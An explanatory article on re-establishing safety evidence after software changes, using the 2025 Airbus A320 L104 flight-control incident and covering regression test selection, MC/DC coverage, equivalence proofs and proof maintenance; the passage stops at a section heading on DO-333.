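# Verifying safety-critical software after a change: regression testing and statistical evidence from deployment

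## What a software change does to the evidence of safety

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people. It moves the control surfaces of airliners, shuts down nuclear reactors and brakes trains. Its makers assemble evidence that it is safe before the first version enters service, then keep changing it throughout its use to repair defects, add functions or suit new hardware. After each change, engineers have to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applies, because it all concerns a slightly different program. They rely partly on work done before release, including regression testing (rerunning earlier tests on the changed version to look for things that used to work and now fail), and partly on statistics from operation.

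### The Airbus A320 and software standard L104

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark, cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air, when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. French investigators, relaying US data in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, reported that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet. But 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) file reproduced by the independent index NTSB Reports.

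Airbus's inquiry led to the elevator aileron computer, or ELAC, which sends commands to the elevators, the tail surfaces that set the angle of the nose. Airbus's *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), sent to airlines on 28 November, described a vulnerability to solar flares in one type of this computer, the ELAC B, when it runs software standard L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Airbus found no such vulnerability in earlier software for the same computer, and its remedy was to reinstall the previous standard, L103+, which takes about three hours. Also on 28 November, EASA, the European regulator, issued *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), which required the correction before the next passenger flight.

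Around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and fewer than 100 still needed correcting by 1 December (Airbus, 2025). Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that most needed only the older software, but that about 1,000 of the oldest also needed a hardware change. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) put the number at about 550 of 2,007 US-registered aircraft.

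The affected standard and the fix are well established, but the cause is not. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, issued in July 2026, retains the restrictions on L104 and only widens the list of acceptable replacements. In the same directive, EASA still calls the ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor". AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* dates the NTSB's preliminary report to 29 January 2026, and the NTSB's latest available file still describes the investigation as ongoing.

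The trigger of the incident is in doubt. Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. An expert at the University of Surrey found this puzzling, because radiation on 30 October, the day of the incident, was normal for that altitude. The big increase came nearly two weeks later, on 11 November.

It is also unclear how a software change could make a computer more sensitive to radiation, because a high-energy particle can flip a bit in a memory cell or processor whatever program is running. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes how designers normally contain the damage. The main defence is redundancy, in which several channels perform the same calculation and a vote discards the odd result. The program can also protect its own data. On the landing gear of the Airbus A380, Daniels and colleagues kept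 three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted. When a particle corrupted one copy, the software detected the disagreement and restored the value from the other two. This second method depends on developers deciding which values are critical, so when they add a function, they have to remember to protect its new data.

Daniels's explanation of the A320 event follows from this. Daniels suspects that L104 added functions that the other channel or channels did not cross-check, and that the software did too little to protect their data. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, Ladkin (2025) considered a related possibility, that L104 acts on certain internal states that L103+ ignored, and that a flipped bit can imitate one of those states. Ladkin also thought that a difference in hardware might be responsible, and remained puzzled. The BEA adds that the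 upset probably happened during a switchover between ELACs, which neither account explains. *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows* (Hepher, 2025) reports that Thales, which makes the computer, told Reuters that the function in question runs on software outside Thales's responsibility.

L104 was meant to make the aircraft safer. Airbus lists it as the first step of a programme called "Safety Beyond Standard", and FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes its purpose as protection against loss of control in flight. If Airbus's account is right, the update also weakened the aircraft's tolerance of flipped bits, presumably by accident.

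### Faults, failures and worn parts

A *fault* is a defect in the software, and a *failure* is an occasion when the system does the wrong thing. If Daniels is right, the fault was the missing protection, present in L104 from the day it was written, and the failure was those few seconds over the Gulf. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure if the circumstances that trigger it don't arise.

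Software fails differently from a mechanical part. A bearing wears out, and another of the same type with a different history wears out at a different time. A spare therefore gives protection, and replacing the worn bearing with a new one of the same design restores the machine. Software faults come from the design rather than from wear, so every copy has them, and reinstalling the same version does not remove them. Two computers that run the same program and receive the same inputs will make the same mistake together. This is why an incident on one aircraft led to an order covering thousands.

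An engineer who alters a bracket can usually trace the effects through the parts it touches. Software changes are harder to trace because the parts of a program share memory, data and processor time, so an edit can affect distant code. The number of changed lines is therefore a poor guide to how much could have gone wrong. If a programmer changes a routine to return altitude in metres instead of feet, every other routine that reads the value is now wrong, even though its own code is unchanged. If a new function needs two extra milliseconds in each cycle, an unrelated task may occasionally miss its deadline.

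### How often is too often?

A program does the same thing every time if its inputs and internal state are the same, but its failures can still be described with probabilities because the inputs it will receive in use are uncertain. An *operational profile* records how often each kind of input or situation occurs in real use. An airliner spends hours in level cruise for every minute in a gusting crosswind just above the runway, so tests that spent equal time on both would give a misleading estimate of how often the software fails in service.

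Two measures depend on this profile. For a protection system, which acts only on demand, engineers use the *probability of failure on demand* (pfd). A reactor shutdown system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ fails, on average, once in 10,000 demands. For a system that operates continuously, such as a flight-control computer, they use a *failure rate*, the expected number of failures per hour or per mile.

The pfd is the total probability of all the demands that the software gets wrong, which makes it easy to write down what an update does to it:

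pfd(new) = pfd(old) − P(repaired) + P(broken)

Here P(repaired) is the probability that a demand is one the old version got wrong and the new version gets right. P(broken) is the probability of the reverse, a *regression*. Suppose the old version of the shutdown system fails on 2 demands in 100,000. An update cures every one of those failures, but it also mishandles a combination of sensor readings that occurs in 5 demands in 100,000. The developers have removed every defect they knew about, and the pfd has risen from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. Developers usually know a good deal about P(repaired), since it is often the reason for the update. The difficulty is to put a limit on P(broken). (The formula also takes the operational profile to be the same before and after, which may be wrong if the update changes how people use the system.)

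Safety standards set very low limits on how often a system may fail. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, grades safety functions by "safety integrity level" (SIL), and the table gives the band for each level. It also gives the targets in the certification guidance for large aeroplanes, which depend on how bad the consequences of a failure would be.

| Standard and category | Probability of failure on demand | Failures per hour of operation |
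|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| IEC 61508, SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| IEC 61508, SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| IEC 61508, SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Large aeroplanes, major | – | below about 10⁻⁵ |
| Large aeroplanes, hazardous | – | below about 10⁻⁷ |
| Large aeroplanes, catastrophic | – | below about 10⁻⁹ |

A rate of one failure in 10⁹ hours is equivalent to one in about 114,000 years of continuous running. But a fleet of 6,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 18 million hours annually, and at that rate would see one such failure in about 55 years.

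These targets apply to whole functions, including hardware. For software, aviation authorities ask manufacturers to follow a development and checking process, set out in the standard DO-178C, that becomes stricter as the possible consequences of a failure become worse. They do not ask for a calculated failure rate for the software by itself, partly because nobody can run a program long enough before release to observe a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour directly.

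### Evidence before release and evidence from service

Software is tested against a *specification*, a precise statement of what it must do, such as "if two of the three pressure sensors read above 160 bar, command a shutdown within 200 milliseconds". A *test oracle* is the means of deciding whether a test's output is right. For this requirement, a routine that times the shutdown command would be enough. For others, the oracle may be an engineer's judgement or the output of the previous version. Neither a specification nor an oracle helps with a requirement that nobody wrote down. If the specification of a new flight-control function does not mention flipped bits, a tester who works only from that specification has no reason to test how the function handles them.

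Makers of safety-critical systems commonly present their evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case for the shutdown system might claim a pfd below 10⁻⁴ at one particular reactor, and support the claim with design analysis, test results and operating records. The stated use matters. Airbus's alert applied to L104 on the newer A320neo family, but on older models only if they had upturned wingtips called sharklets or a particular function that reduces wing loads. The order to replace L104 did not cover older aircraft with neither feature, although they ran the same program.

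After a change, the safety case can include two kinds of evidence, which rest on different assumptions about how the new version relates to the old one.

Pre-release evidence comes from analysis, retesting and proof. A team that repeated all of this work on the new version would not need to assume anything about the old one, but few teams have the resources to do so. They usually keep the earlier results for the parts they believe are unaffected and choose which tests to run again, which assumes they can tell how far the effects of the change extend. Even a full repeat would depend on a correct specification and on tests that cover the circumstances that matter. L104 reached thousands of aircraft with its vulnerability, so any checks before its release either missed the problem or were not designed to find it.

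Deployment evidence is the record of failures and failure-free operation in real service. It is valuable because it comes from the true operational profile, including situations that nobody thought to specify. But the record covers only the version that was in service, and a new version starts with no hours. Anyone who cites the old version's record in favour of the new one assumes that the new one fails no more often, or at least is worse by no more than some known amount. The record alone cannot support that assumption, because the old version never exhibited the failures that make up P(broken). Waiting for the new version to build up its own record risks harm, which in the case of L104 included 22 injuries. Daniels was surprised that the upset came so soon after the software's release, and took this as a sign that flipped bits are fairly common and that most avionics cope with them.

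Going back to L103+ was fast, and it also restored the exact program that the earlier record covered, so nobody had to argue that two versions were alike. But it removed whatever protection L104 had added. Airlines sometimes choose the older version without an order from a regulator. In *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions*, Ostrower (2026) reported in October that US operators of the Boeing 737 Max avoided updating its flight management software because of a series of bugs.

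In practice, the two kinds of evidence depend on each other. If engineers can show by analysis that an update changes only the layout of a maintenance screen, the old version's flying hours remain good evidence about the flight controls. This argument works only if the program has distinct parts and engineers can tell which of them changed.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers called *weights*, which an algorithm sets during training. The network takes in other numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed rule (such as replacing any negative total with zero) and passes the answer to the next layer. The last layer might give the probability that there is a pedestrian in the image.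 To train the network, the algorithm runs it on a large number of examples, works out which small adjustment to each weight would reduce the error, makes those adjustments, and repeats the process many times. Large networks have billions of weights. Retraining runs the process again with new or additional examples, starting either from the existing weights or from scratch, and it commonly alters nearly all of them, even if the surrounding code stays the same. An engineer who retrains a network on extra pictures of pedestrians in snow cannot identify a separate part for clear weather that has stayed the same, because the network uses many of the same weights in both conditions.

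## Change impact analysis and regression testing

In most ordinary software, unlike in a retrained neural network, engineers can identify parts that an update did not affect. They do this through a *change impact analysis*, a documented search for everything the change could affect, and use the result to decide what to verify again. Much of this repeated verification is regression testing.

### One change through the aviation process

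Suppose a computer on an airliner warns the pilots when an engine's oil pressure falls below a limit. Crews report false warnings, and the developers trace them to brief dips in the sensor signal. They change perhaps ten lines of code so that the computer warns the pilots only after the pressure has stayed below the limit for three seconds.

In the United States, the main guidance on what they do next is the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to comply with the regulations. Anyone who modifies previously approved software has to work out the extent of the change, its effects, and what verification would show that the software still performs its intended function. They then carry out that verification and summarise the analysis in the documents they submit for approval. A companion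 circular, the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), lists what the analysis should cover. The list in the European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), is nearly identical. Applied to the oil-pressure warning, it might look like this:

| Item in the analysis | Oil-pressure warning |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Version 4.2, the release that the new version builds on |
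| Problem reports | False warnings during brief dips in the signal |
| New functions | A three-second delay before the warning |
| Software level (how strict the development process must be) | The same, unless a late warning is more dangerous than the safety assessment assumed |
| Tools and processes | A newer compiler |
| Processor and other hardware | No change |
| Configuration data | The length of the delay, stored as a setting |
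| Interfaces | The warning signal, which also goes to a maintenance recorder |
| Requirements, design and code | Everything edited, and everything unedited that the edits affect |

The last row requires most of the work. If an existing requirement calls for a warning within one second of a real loss of pressure, the code no longer meets it. Before anyone rewrites the requirement, safety engineers have to decide whether it is safe for pilots to learn of an oil leak three seconds later. The maintenance recorder will also now log the start of every event three seconds late, even though nobody edited its code.

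The compiler deserves more suspicion than its place in the table suggests, because a newer version may translate unedited source code into different machine instructions. If the compiler has changed, showing that a routine's source is the same in both versions of the software does not show that the aircraft will run the same instructions.

The current circulars give little detail on how to find the items affected by a change. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) gave more, but the agency deleted the relevant chapters when it issued the much shorter *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018). The deleted chapters are no longer policy but still describe the job usefully. Engineers traced each change from the requirements through the design and code to the tests. They followed the flow of data and control to see which components called the edited one or exchanged values with it. They checked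 that the change had not weakened any partition, a barrier that stops one function from disturbing another. They also measured how much memory, processing time and input/output capacity remained.

The FAA gave example thresholds for some of these. A change could adversely affect safety if it left less than 5% of memory or less than 10% of processing time spare. If a computer repeats its tasks every 20 milliseconds and they take 17, 15% of its processing time is spare. A change that adds 2 milliseconds cuts this to 5%, which is below the 10% threshold even though every task still finishes on time.

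The same guidelines divided changes into major and minor. Once the FAA had accepted a company's procedure for telling them apart, minor changes needed little further oversight. A new format for maintenance information might count as minor. The list of changes that could affect flight safety included changes to pilot warnings, so the ten-line edit to the oil-pressure warning would probably have been major. The FAA explicitly ruled out classifying changes by the number of lines changed.

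Other industries have similar rules. Under IEC 61508, a company that wants to modify a system first analyses the effect on safety. If the change affects safety, the company goes back to the appropriate stage of development and repeats the work from there. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, organises the process around a change request. Engineers identify which documents and evidence the change would affect, and an authorised person accepts or rejects the request. The standard also requires an impact analysis when a carmaker puts an existing system into a different vehicle, even if the software stays the same.

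### Tracing the evidence that no longer applies

After an update from version 4.2 to 4.3, the safety case must support a claim about version 4.3. A timing analysis of version 4.2 may no longer help support that claim, even though it is still correct for the old version. To find such problems, engineers have traditionally checked each piece of evidence and each step of the argument by hand.

*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) proposed automating part of the search for affected evidence. Each item of evidence would carry a version number and an "input manifest", a list of the documents and models used to produce it, with their versions. Each claim in the argument would carry the version of the design it describes. A program could then compare these labels with the current versions. If a manifest lists version 1.0 of the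 architecture and the current version is 1.1, the program would flag the evidence as suspect.

Their example is a system that monitors the fuel level in a heavy road vehicle. Running out of fuel is dangerous because the engine also powers the steering and brakes. The software has five threads, sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor. The researchers had used a model checker, a tool that explores the states a model can reach, to show that the threads meet their deadlines and cannot get stuck. In the example, an engineer then simplifies the design by moving the fuel-estimation tasks into the thread that issues low-fuel warnings and deleting the thread that used to run them. The manifest of the earlier analysis lists the old architecture, so the program marks that analysis for repetition. It also marks a claim about the old architecture, since the claim might describe a thread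 that no longer exists.

Evidence often depends on other evidence. For example, a laboratory might estimate a component's reliability by running it until it fails. Engineers might then use that estimate in a table of possible failures, and use the table's numbers to calculate overall risk. If the manifests record all of these dependencies, a program can trace them from a changed component to the final calculation.

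Jaradat, Graydon and Bate had not yet built or evaluated such a tool. It would probably flag too much, because renaming a thread creates a new version of the architecture just as deleting one does, and an engineer would have to judge each case. It would also miss any assumption that nobody had written into a manifest. For example, if a fuel monitor was tested on level roads and the vehicles then start operating in the mountains, the test evidence becomes weaker even though no version number has changed.

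### Selecting the tests to rerun

A team with thousands of tests may want to rerun only those that a change could affect. *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1997) gives an algorithm for selecting these tests for ordinary code and proves that, under certain conditions, it omits no existing test that could reveal a fault in the changed program.

The algorithm works on *control flow graphs*, which have a node for each statement in a program and arrows, called edges, from each node to the statements that can run next. An ordinary statement has one outgoing edge, while a condition has two, one for true and one for false.

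Their worked example is a short procedure, "avg", which averages the numbers in a file and reports an error if it meets a negative one. Node D holds the declarations of variables, P3 decides whether there is another number to process, and P4 checks whether that number is negative. There are three tests:

| Test | File contents | Expected result | Route through the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | empty | 0 | entry, D, S1, S2, P3, S9, S10, exit |
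| t2 | −1 | error | entry, D, S1, S2, P3, P4, S5, exit |
| t3 | 1 2 3 | 2 | entry, D, S1, S2, P3, then P4, S6, S7, S8 and back to P3 for each number, then S9, S10, exit |

The procedure for selecting tests is as follows:

1. Run every test on the old version and record which edges it crosses.
2. Build the control flow graphs of the old and new versions.
3. Start at both entry points and walk through the two graphs together, always taking the same branch in each.
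4. Before each step, compare the text of the next statement in the old version with its counterpart in the new one. If they match, move on to them. If they do not match, select every test that crossed the edge to that statement in the old version, and go no further down that path.
5. Stop when every path has ended at a difference, at the exit or at a pair of statements that the walk has already compared.

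Suppose that a developer edits S5, the statement that handles a negative number. The walk finds matching statements from the entry to P3, where it branches. The branch through S9 and S10 matches all the way to the exit, so it adds no tests. On the other branch, P4 matches and the walk branches again. One path reaches S5, where the text differs, so the algorithm looks up which tests crossed the edge from P4 to S5 and finds only t2. On the other path, S6, S7 and S8 all match and lead back to P3, which the walk has already visited. The algorithm therefore selects t2 alone.

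If the developer edits S10 instead, the only difference is at the end of the edge from S9 to S10. Tests t1 and t3 crossed that edge, so the algorithm selects them. It omits t2, which left the procedure through S5. If the edit were near the start of the procedure, where all three tests take the same route, the algorithm would select all of them.

Rothermel and Harrold call a selection method *safe* if it never omits an existing test that could reveal a fault in the new version. They argue that their method is safe because a test that runs the same statements in the same order in both versions, with nothing else different, must produce the same output. The old version's output was right, so the new version's is too. A test can therefore fail only if it reaches a statement that differs, and the walk selects every test that crossed an edge to a first difference.

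This reasoning also covers effects on distant code. If a routine switches from feet to metres, a test must run the edited routine before it can expose the resulting failures elsewhere, so the algorithm selects that test. Changing how a variable is stored can cause a failure even if every other line is the same, so the algorithm treats declarations as a node of the graph.

The guarantee holds only if the old version passed every test and each test is still valid. An old test that requires the oil-pressure warning within one second would now fail correct software, so somebody has to remove or correct it first. Apart from the code, everything that could affect the result, including the hardware and operating system, must also stay constant. Rothermel and Harrold call this "controlled regression testing", and it is the condition that safety-critical systems are most likely to violate.

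A safe method may select tests that it could have left out. *On the Limit of Control Flow Analysis for Regression Test Selection* (Ball, 1998) gives an example in which a program checks condition A, does some extra work if A is true, and then checks condition C. The new version has two copies of the check on C, one for each outcome of A, and only the copy for "A is true" leads to different behaviour. A test in which A is false does what it did before. The original algorithm still selects it, because it uses only the fact that the test crossed an edge leaving C, and one copy of that edge now leads to a difference. Ball's improved version also checks whether the test could have reached that copy, and leaves out the test with a similar amount of computation. But Ball showed that for programs with loops, no method of this kind can avoid every needless selection unless it records each test's complete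 path.

How much work test selection saves depends on the program and on where the change falls. Rothermel and Harrold first tried test selection on seven C programs of 141 to 512 lines, for which other researchers had created 132 faulty versions. On average, their algorithm selected 55.6% of the tests. For the program "replace", which has 5,542 tests, it selected between 52 and all of them, depending on the version. The savings were much larger when they tried it on a 49,316-line component of an internet game, using five real modified versions and 1,035 tests that they wrote from the game's documentation. The algorithm selected 4.8% of these tests on average and cut the total time, including an estimate of the analysis time, by 82% to 93%.

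### New code that no test has run

A selection algorithm can only choose among existing tests. Suppose the developers of "avg" add a check just before S6 that rejects any number above 1,000. The algorithm selects t3, the only test that reached S6. The file for t3 contains 1, 2 and 3, so the test passes without running the code that rejects large numbers, even though the selection was safe in the technical sense.

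*Structural coverage* measures how much of a program's code the tests have exercised. To measure it, developers add instructions that record which statements and branches run. For the new version, the record would show that no test had taken the "above 1,000" branch, and the developers would then write the missing test. Sometimes they find instead that no requirement calls for the branch, which means either the requirements are incomplete or the code should not be there.

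Testers use several degrees of coverage. *Statement coverage* means that every statement has run at least once. *Decision coverage* means that every decision, such as the test in an "if" statement, has come out both true and false. Aviation authorities expect more for level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that tests for this software must achieve *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC. The tests must make every condition within a decision both true and false, and show that each condition can change the decision's outcome while the others stay fixed.

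Take the rule that an aircraft may deploy its thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards to slow it after landing, only if it is on the ground *and* the pilot has selected reverse. Suppose that the programmer writes "or" by mistake:

| Test | On the ground | Reverse selected | Correct result | Result with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | deploy | deploy |
| 2 | false | true | stay closed | deploy |
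| 3 | true | false | stay closed | deploy |
| 4 | false | false | stay closed | stay closed |

Tests 1 and 4 achieve decision coverage and give each condition both values, but the faulty program passes them. MC/DC requires tests 1, 2 and 3. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the aircraft's position, and tests 1 and 3 differ only in the pilot's selection, so in correct code each pair shows that changing one condition changes the outcome. The faulty program fails tests 2 and 3, and would have deployed the reversers in the air.

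For a decision with *n* independent conditions, MC/DC normally takes *n* + 1 tests, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024. *Multi-condition Software Requirements*, a page of NASA's software engineering handbook, requires MC/DC for the agency's safety-critical software unless a project obtains a waiver.

Even complete coverage can miss faults. If the programmer of "avg" wrote "1,000 or above" instead of "above 1,000", tests with the numbers 5 and 2,000 would exercise both branches and pass. Only a file containing exactly 1,000 would reveal the mistake. NASA recommends testing just below, at and just above each limit. It also warns developers to check that the code does the right thing, not just that it runs.

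Running a faulty statement often causes no visible failure. In one version of the program "replace", 4,658 tests ran the modified code and only three of them failed. A tester who picked one of those tests at random would have had a 0.064% chance of finding the fault. Rothermel and Harrold used this case to question methods that save time by running a single test for each change. It is also a reason for caution in interpreting coverage reports. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that the industry relies on coverage anyway because nobody has found an objective test measure of software quality, and because conclusions drawn without testing every possible input are "fraught with danger".

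### From "all tests pass" to "still safe"

When every test passes, the developers know that the new version gives the expected results for those inputs on that equipment. But the change may still have made the software unsafe, even if they have done everything described above.

The regression suite may lack the important test, because it dates from the old version and concentrates on what that version did and on the mistakes its developers anticipated. The standard answer is to write new tests as well. Rothermel and Harrold describe a process in which developers run the selected tests, then write new ones wherever the changed program or its specification needs them, and add these to the suite. The FAA's old guidelines also called for new tests where the earlier testing had been deficient. New tests work well for new functions that somebody has specified, but they help less with situations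 nobody considered, because a developer who overlooked a situation in the code may well overlook it in the tests.

Requirements may be wrong, and tests based on them will not reveal the error. If three seconds is too long to wait before warning of an oil leak, a test that checks for a three-second delay will still pass. Requirements can also become wrong while the software stays the same. The FAA gave the example of an air data computer approved for piston aircraft flying below 14,500 feet and then installed in a corporate jet flying at 50,000 feet. The old tests would presumably all still pass, but few would cover the conditions in which the computer now has to work.

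More retesting does not help if a requirement is wrong. The better remedy is independent review, in which people who did not make the change compare the requirements with the hazards and ask whether the specified behaviour is safe. A reviewer could challenge the three-second delay without running the program. But reviewers usually work from the same documents as the developers and may share their assumptions, and it is hard to measure how many errors they find.

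Timing and hardware cause a different problem, because they undermine test selection. Suppose that the new oil-pressure code runs for longer and occasionally makes a fuel display miss its deadline. The selection algorithm omits the fuel display's tests because they run none of the edited statements. The proof that the algorithm is safe does not apply here, because it holds only if conditions such as the time available to the fuel display stay constant. The proof also does not apply when the software moves to another processor.

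A full rerun on the real hardware would at least include the fuel-display tests. It also protects against mistakes in the impact analysis, since it does not depend on anyone's judgement about which parts the change affects. Whether it is practical depends on the tests. All 1,035 tests of the internet game took about six hours, so a team could easily run them overnight, but that time excludes checking the results, which Rothermel and Harrold could not automate. A suite that includes flight tests or weeks on a laboratory rig is much harder to rerun in full, so the team has to rely more on the impact analysis.

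Rerunning the full test suite can still miss faults. If a display misses its deadline only when two rare events coincide, another run will probably not reveal it. The tests also reproduce only the disturbances that someone has built into them, so an ordinary rerun would not have shown how the A320's L104 software responds to a flipped bit unless testers had deliberately flipped bits.

Passing every regression test also does not establish a probability of failure, because testers choose inputs to cover requirements, branches and boundary values rather than to match the operational profile. A program that passes 1,000 such tests may still fail on more than one in 1,000 real demands if the suite omits common demands that the program handles incorrectly.

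## Proving that the changed program is correct

A *formal proof* is a mathematical argument that a program has a stated property for every input, given stated assumptions, in enough detail for a computer to check each step. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, gives the example of lean-zip, a data compression program with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any data returns the original, which a tester could check only for particular files.

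A proof covers many inputs by dividing them into cases. Suppose the oil-pressure computer runs the following function every 20 milliseconds. The function counts consecutive cycles with the pressure below 40, and its caller turns on the warning when the count reaches 150, or three seconds.

```
int16 next_count(int16 pressure, int16 count) {
    if (pressure >= 40) return 0;
    return count + 1;
}
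```

Each input is a 16-bit number, so there are about 4.3 billion combinations. A proof needs only a few cases, and anyone who attempts one soon finds a fault. The largest number that fits in 16 bits here is 32,767, and adding 1 to it typically gives −32,768. After just under 11 minutes of continuous low pressure, the warning would go out. Few testers would wait that long. The developers fix the fault with one new line:

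```
int16 next_count(int16 pressure, int16 count) {
    if (pressure >= 40) return 0;
    if (count >= 150) return 150;
    return count + 1;
}
```

After changing a function, engineers can either prove that the new version matches the old one except where they meant to change it, or keep the old specification and repair the proof that the function meets it.

### Comparing the two versions

Godlin and Strichman, in *Regression verification*, argue that proving two similar versions equivalent is often easier than proving one of them correct. The old version serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one. The problem also splits naturally into smaller ones, and the facts needed to handle loops usually follow from the similarity of the two programs.

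The two versions of next_count are not strictly equivalent. If the pressure is low and the count is 150, the old version returns 151 and the new one returns 150. But the calling function checks only whether the count has reached 150, so the developers need to prove only that both versions turn the warning on and off in the same cycles. Each version's result becomes its own input in the next cycle, so the two counts can drift apart. The proof therefore needs a relation between them that every cycle preserves. Here it is that *either the counts are equal, or both are at least 150*:

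1. Both counts start at 0, so they are equal.
2. If the pressure is 40 or above, both versions return 0, and the counts are equal again.
3. If the pressure is low and the counts are equal and below 150, both versions add 1, and the counts stay equal.
4. If the pressure is low and both counts are at least 150, the old version adds 1 and the new one returns 150. Both counts are still at least 150.

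The warnings therefore match in every cycle except when the old count is 32,767. Step 4 fails in that case because the old version returns a negative number, which is the behavior the developers wanted to change.

Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, call this kind of result *conditional equivalence*. The new version must agree with the old one wherever the old one was correct, and may differ elsewhere. Full equivalence would require the new version to keep the old faults. Their tool checks C functions for conditional equivalence. On a public collection of paired functions, it gave no false proofs among the pairs it could decide, and it found nine pairs wrongly labelled as equivalent. The method assumes that both versions finish running, so it would miss a change that makes a function loop forever.

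For a larger program, the proof proceeds one function at a time. In the talk *Regression Verification*, Strichman described pairing each function with its counterpart in the other version. Once the tool has proved a pair equivalent, it replaces both functions with a placeholder, assuming only that equal inputs give equal outputs. It doesn't have to analyze those functions again, so the effort depends more on the size of the change than on the size of the program.

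An equivalence proof shows that P(broken), the probability of a regression, is zero for the inputs and behaviour that the proof covers, whatever the operational profile. But it is not evidence that the old version was correct, so if the pressure limit should have been 50, both versions are wrong in the same way.

### Repairing the old proof

The alternative requires a specification for each function, usually called a *contract*. It states what the function may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee in return. For next_count, the contract might be:

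| | Condition | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| May assume | count is between 0 and 32,766 | – |
| Must return | pressure is 40 or above | 0 |
| Must return | pressure is below 40, count is below 150 | count + 1 |
| Must return | pressure is below 40, count is 150 or more | a number from 150 to count + 1 |

The old proof has two cases. At normal pressure the function returns 0, as required. At low pressure it returns count + 1, which satisfies both of the remaining rows, and the assumption rules out overflow. The edit doesn't change the normal-pressure case. The low-pressure case splits in two, because the function now returns 150 if the count is 150 or more, and count + 1 otherwise. Both results satisfy the contract, so the repaired proof is complete.

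The proof for the calling function, which shows that the warning comes on after 150 consecutive cycles of low pressure, does not have to be redone. It relies on the contract of next_count, not on the code inside, and the new code meets the same contract. The developers can also relax the contract, because the new code cannot overflow whatever the count is. The caller's proof then no longer needs the assumption that low pressure never lasts 11 minutes.

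A different edit could require much more rechecking. If the developers decided that a moment of normal pressure should reduce the count by 1 instead of resetting it to 0, the function would break the first guarantee. They would have to change the contract and then recheck the proof of every function that relies on it.

A modular proof also depends on somebody proving all the other contracts. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote contracts for all 25 functions in a C library but proved only 11 of them.

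Two of the agent's proofs, for functions that set up the library, were valid only if other functions met their contracts. *Function Contracts and Beyond* points out that the agent had not established that they did.

### Experience in industry

The best-known proof of a large program is that of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart). It shows that seL4's C code always behaves as an abstract specification requires. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that produced it, the original proof covered 7,500 lines of C and was 200,000 lines long. The whole project, including design and new research, took about 25 person-years. According to the slides of *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification*, the proof has since grown to a million lines covering three processor architectures.

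The effort needed to maintain the seL4 proof has depended on which parts of the proof each change affected. When the team added a system call that combined several existing ones, the code took a day and the proof took less than a week. Another change, to the way programs reply to messages, affected less than 5% of the code but broke properties that the rest of the proof relied on. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

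Airbus has made more use of *static analysis*, in which a tool examines code without running it. Some static analysers can prove that certain errors are impossible by calculating a range that contains every value a variable could take. If the count in the new next_count starts between 0 and 150, its three return statements give 0, 150 or a number from 1 to 150, so the count stays between 0 and 150 and cannot overflow. In 2003, an analyser called Astrée proved that 132,000 lines of the A340's primary flight control software had no run-time errors, such as overflow or division by zero. After a change, engineers can run such a tool again without having to repair a proof. But it would not detect an error that made the warning come on after four seconds instead of three. For some of the A380's software, Airbus has checked that kind of behaviour with contracts and proofs instead of tests of individual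 functions.

Amazon reruns proofs whenever its developers change certain cryptographic code, including s2n, which encrypts internet connections (Dodds, Launchbury and Magill, *Formal Methods at Scale*). The paper reports that carefully designed proofs often pass again without manual repair. This is partly because the specifications are short. In *Proving Amazon's s2n Correct*, three lines specify what 103 lines of message-authentication code should do. For a related library, AWS-LC, AWS (2024) reports that every proof must pass before a change is accepted, and that running them takes about 30 minutes. In 2023, developers proposed 616 changes to the code, and the proofs needed around 16 fixes. Cryptography suits this approach because published standards define exactly what the code should compute, whereas few flight-control functions are defined so clearly.

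### Credit under DO-333

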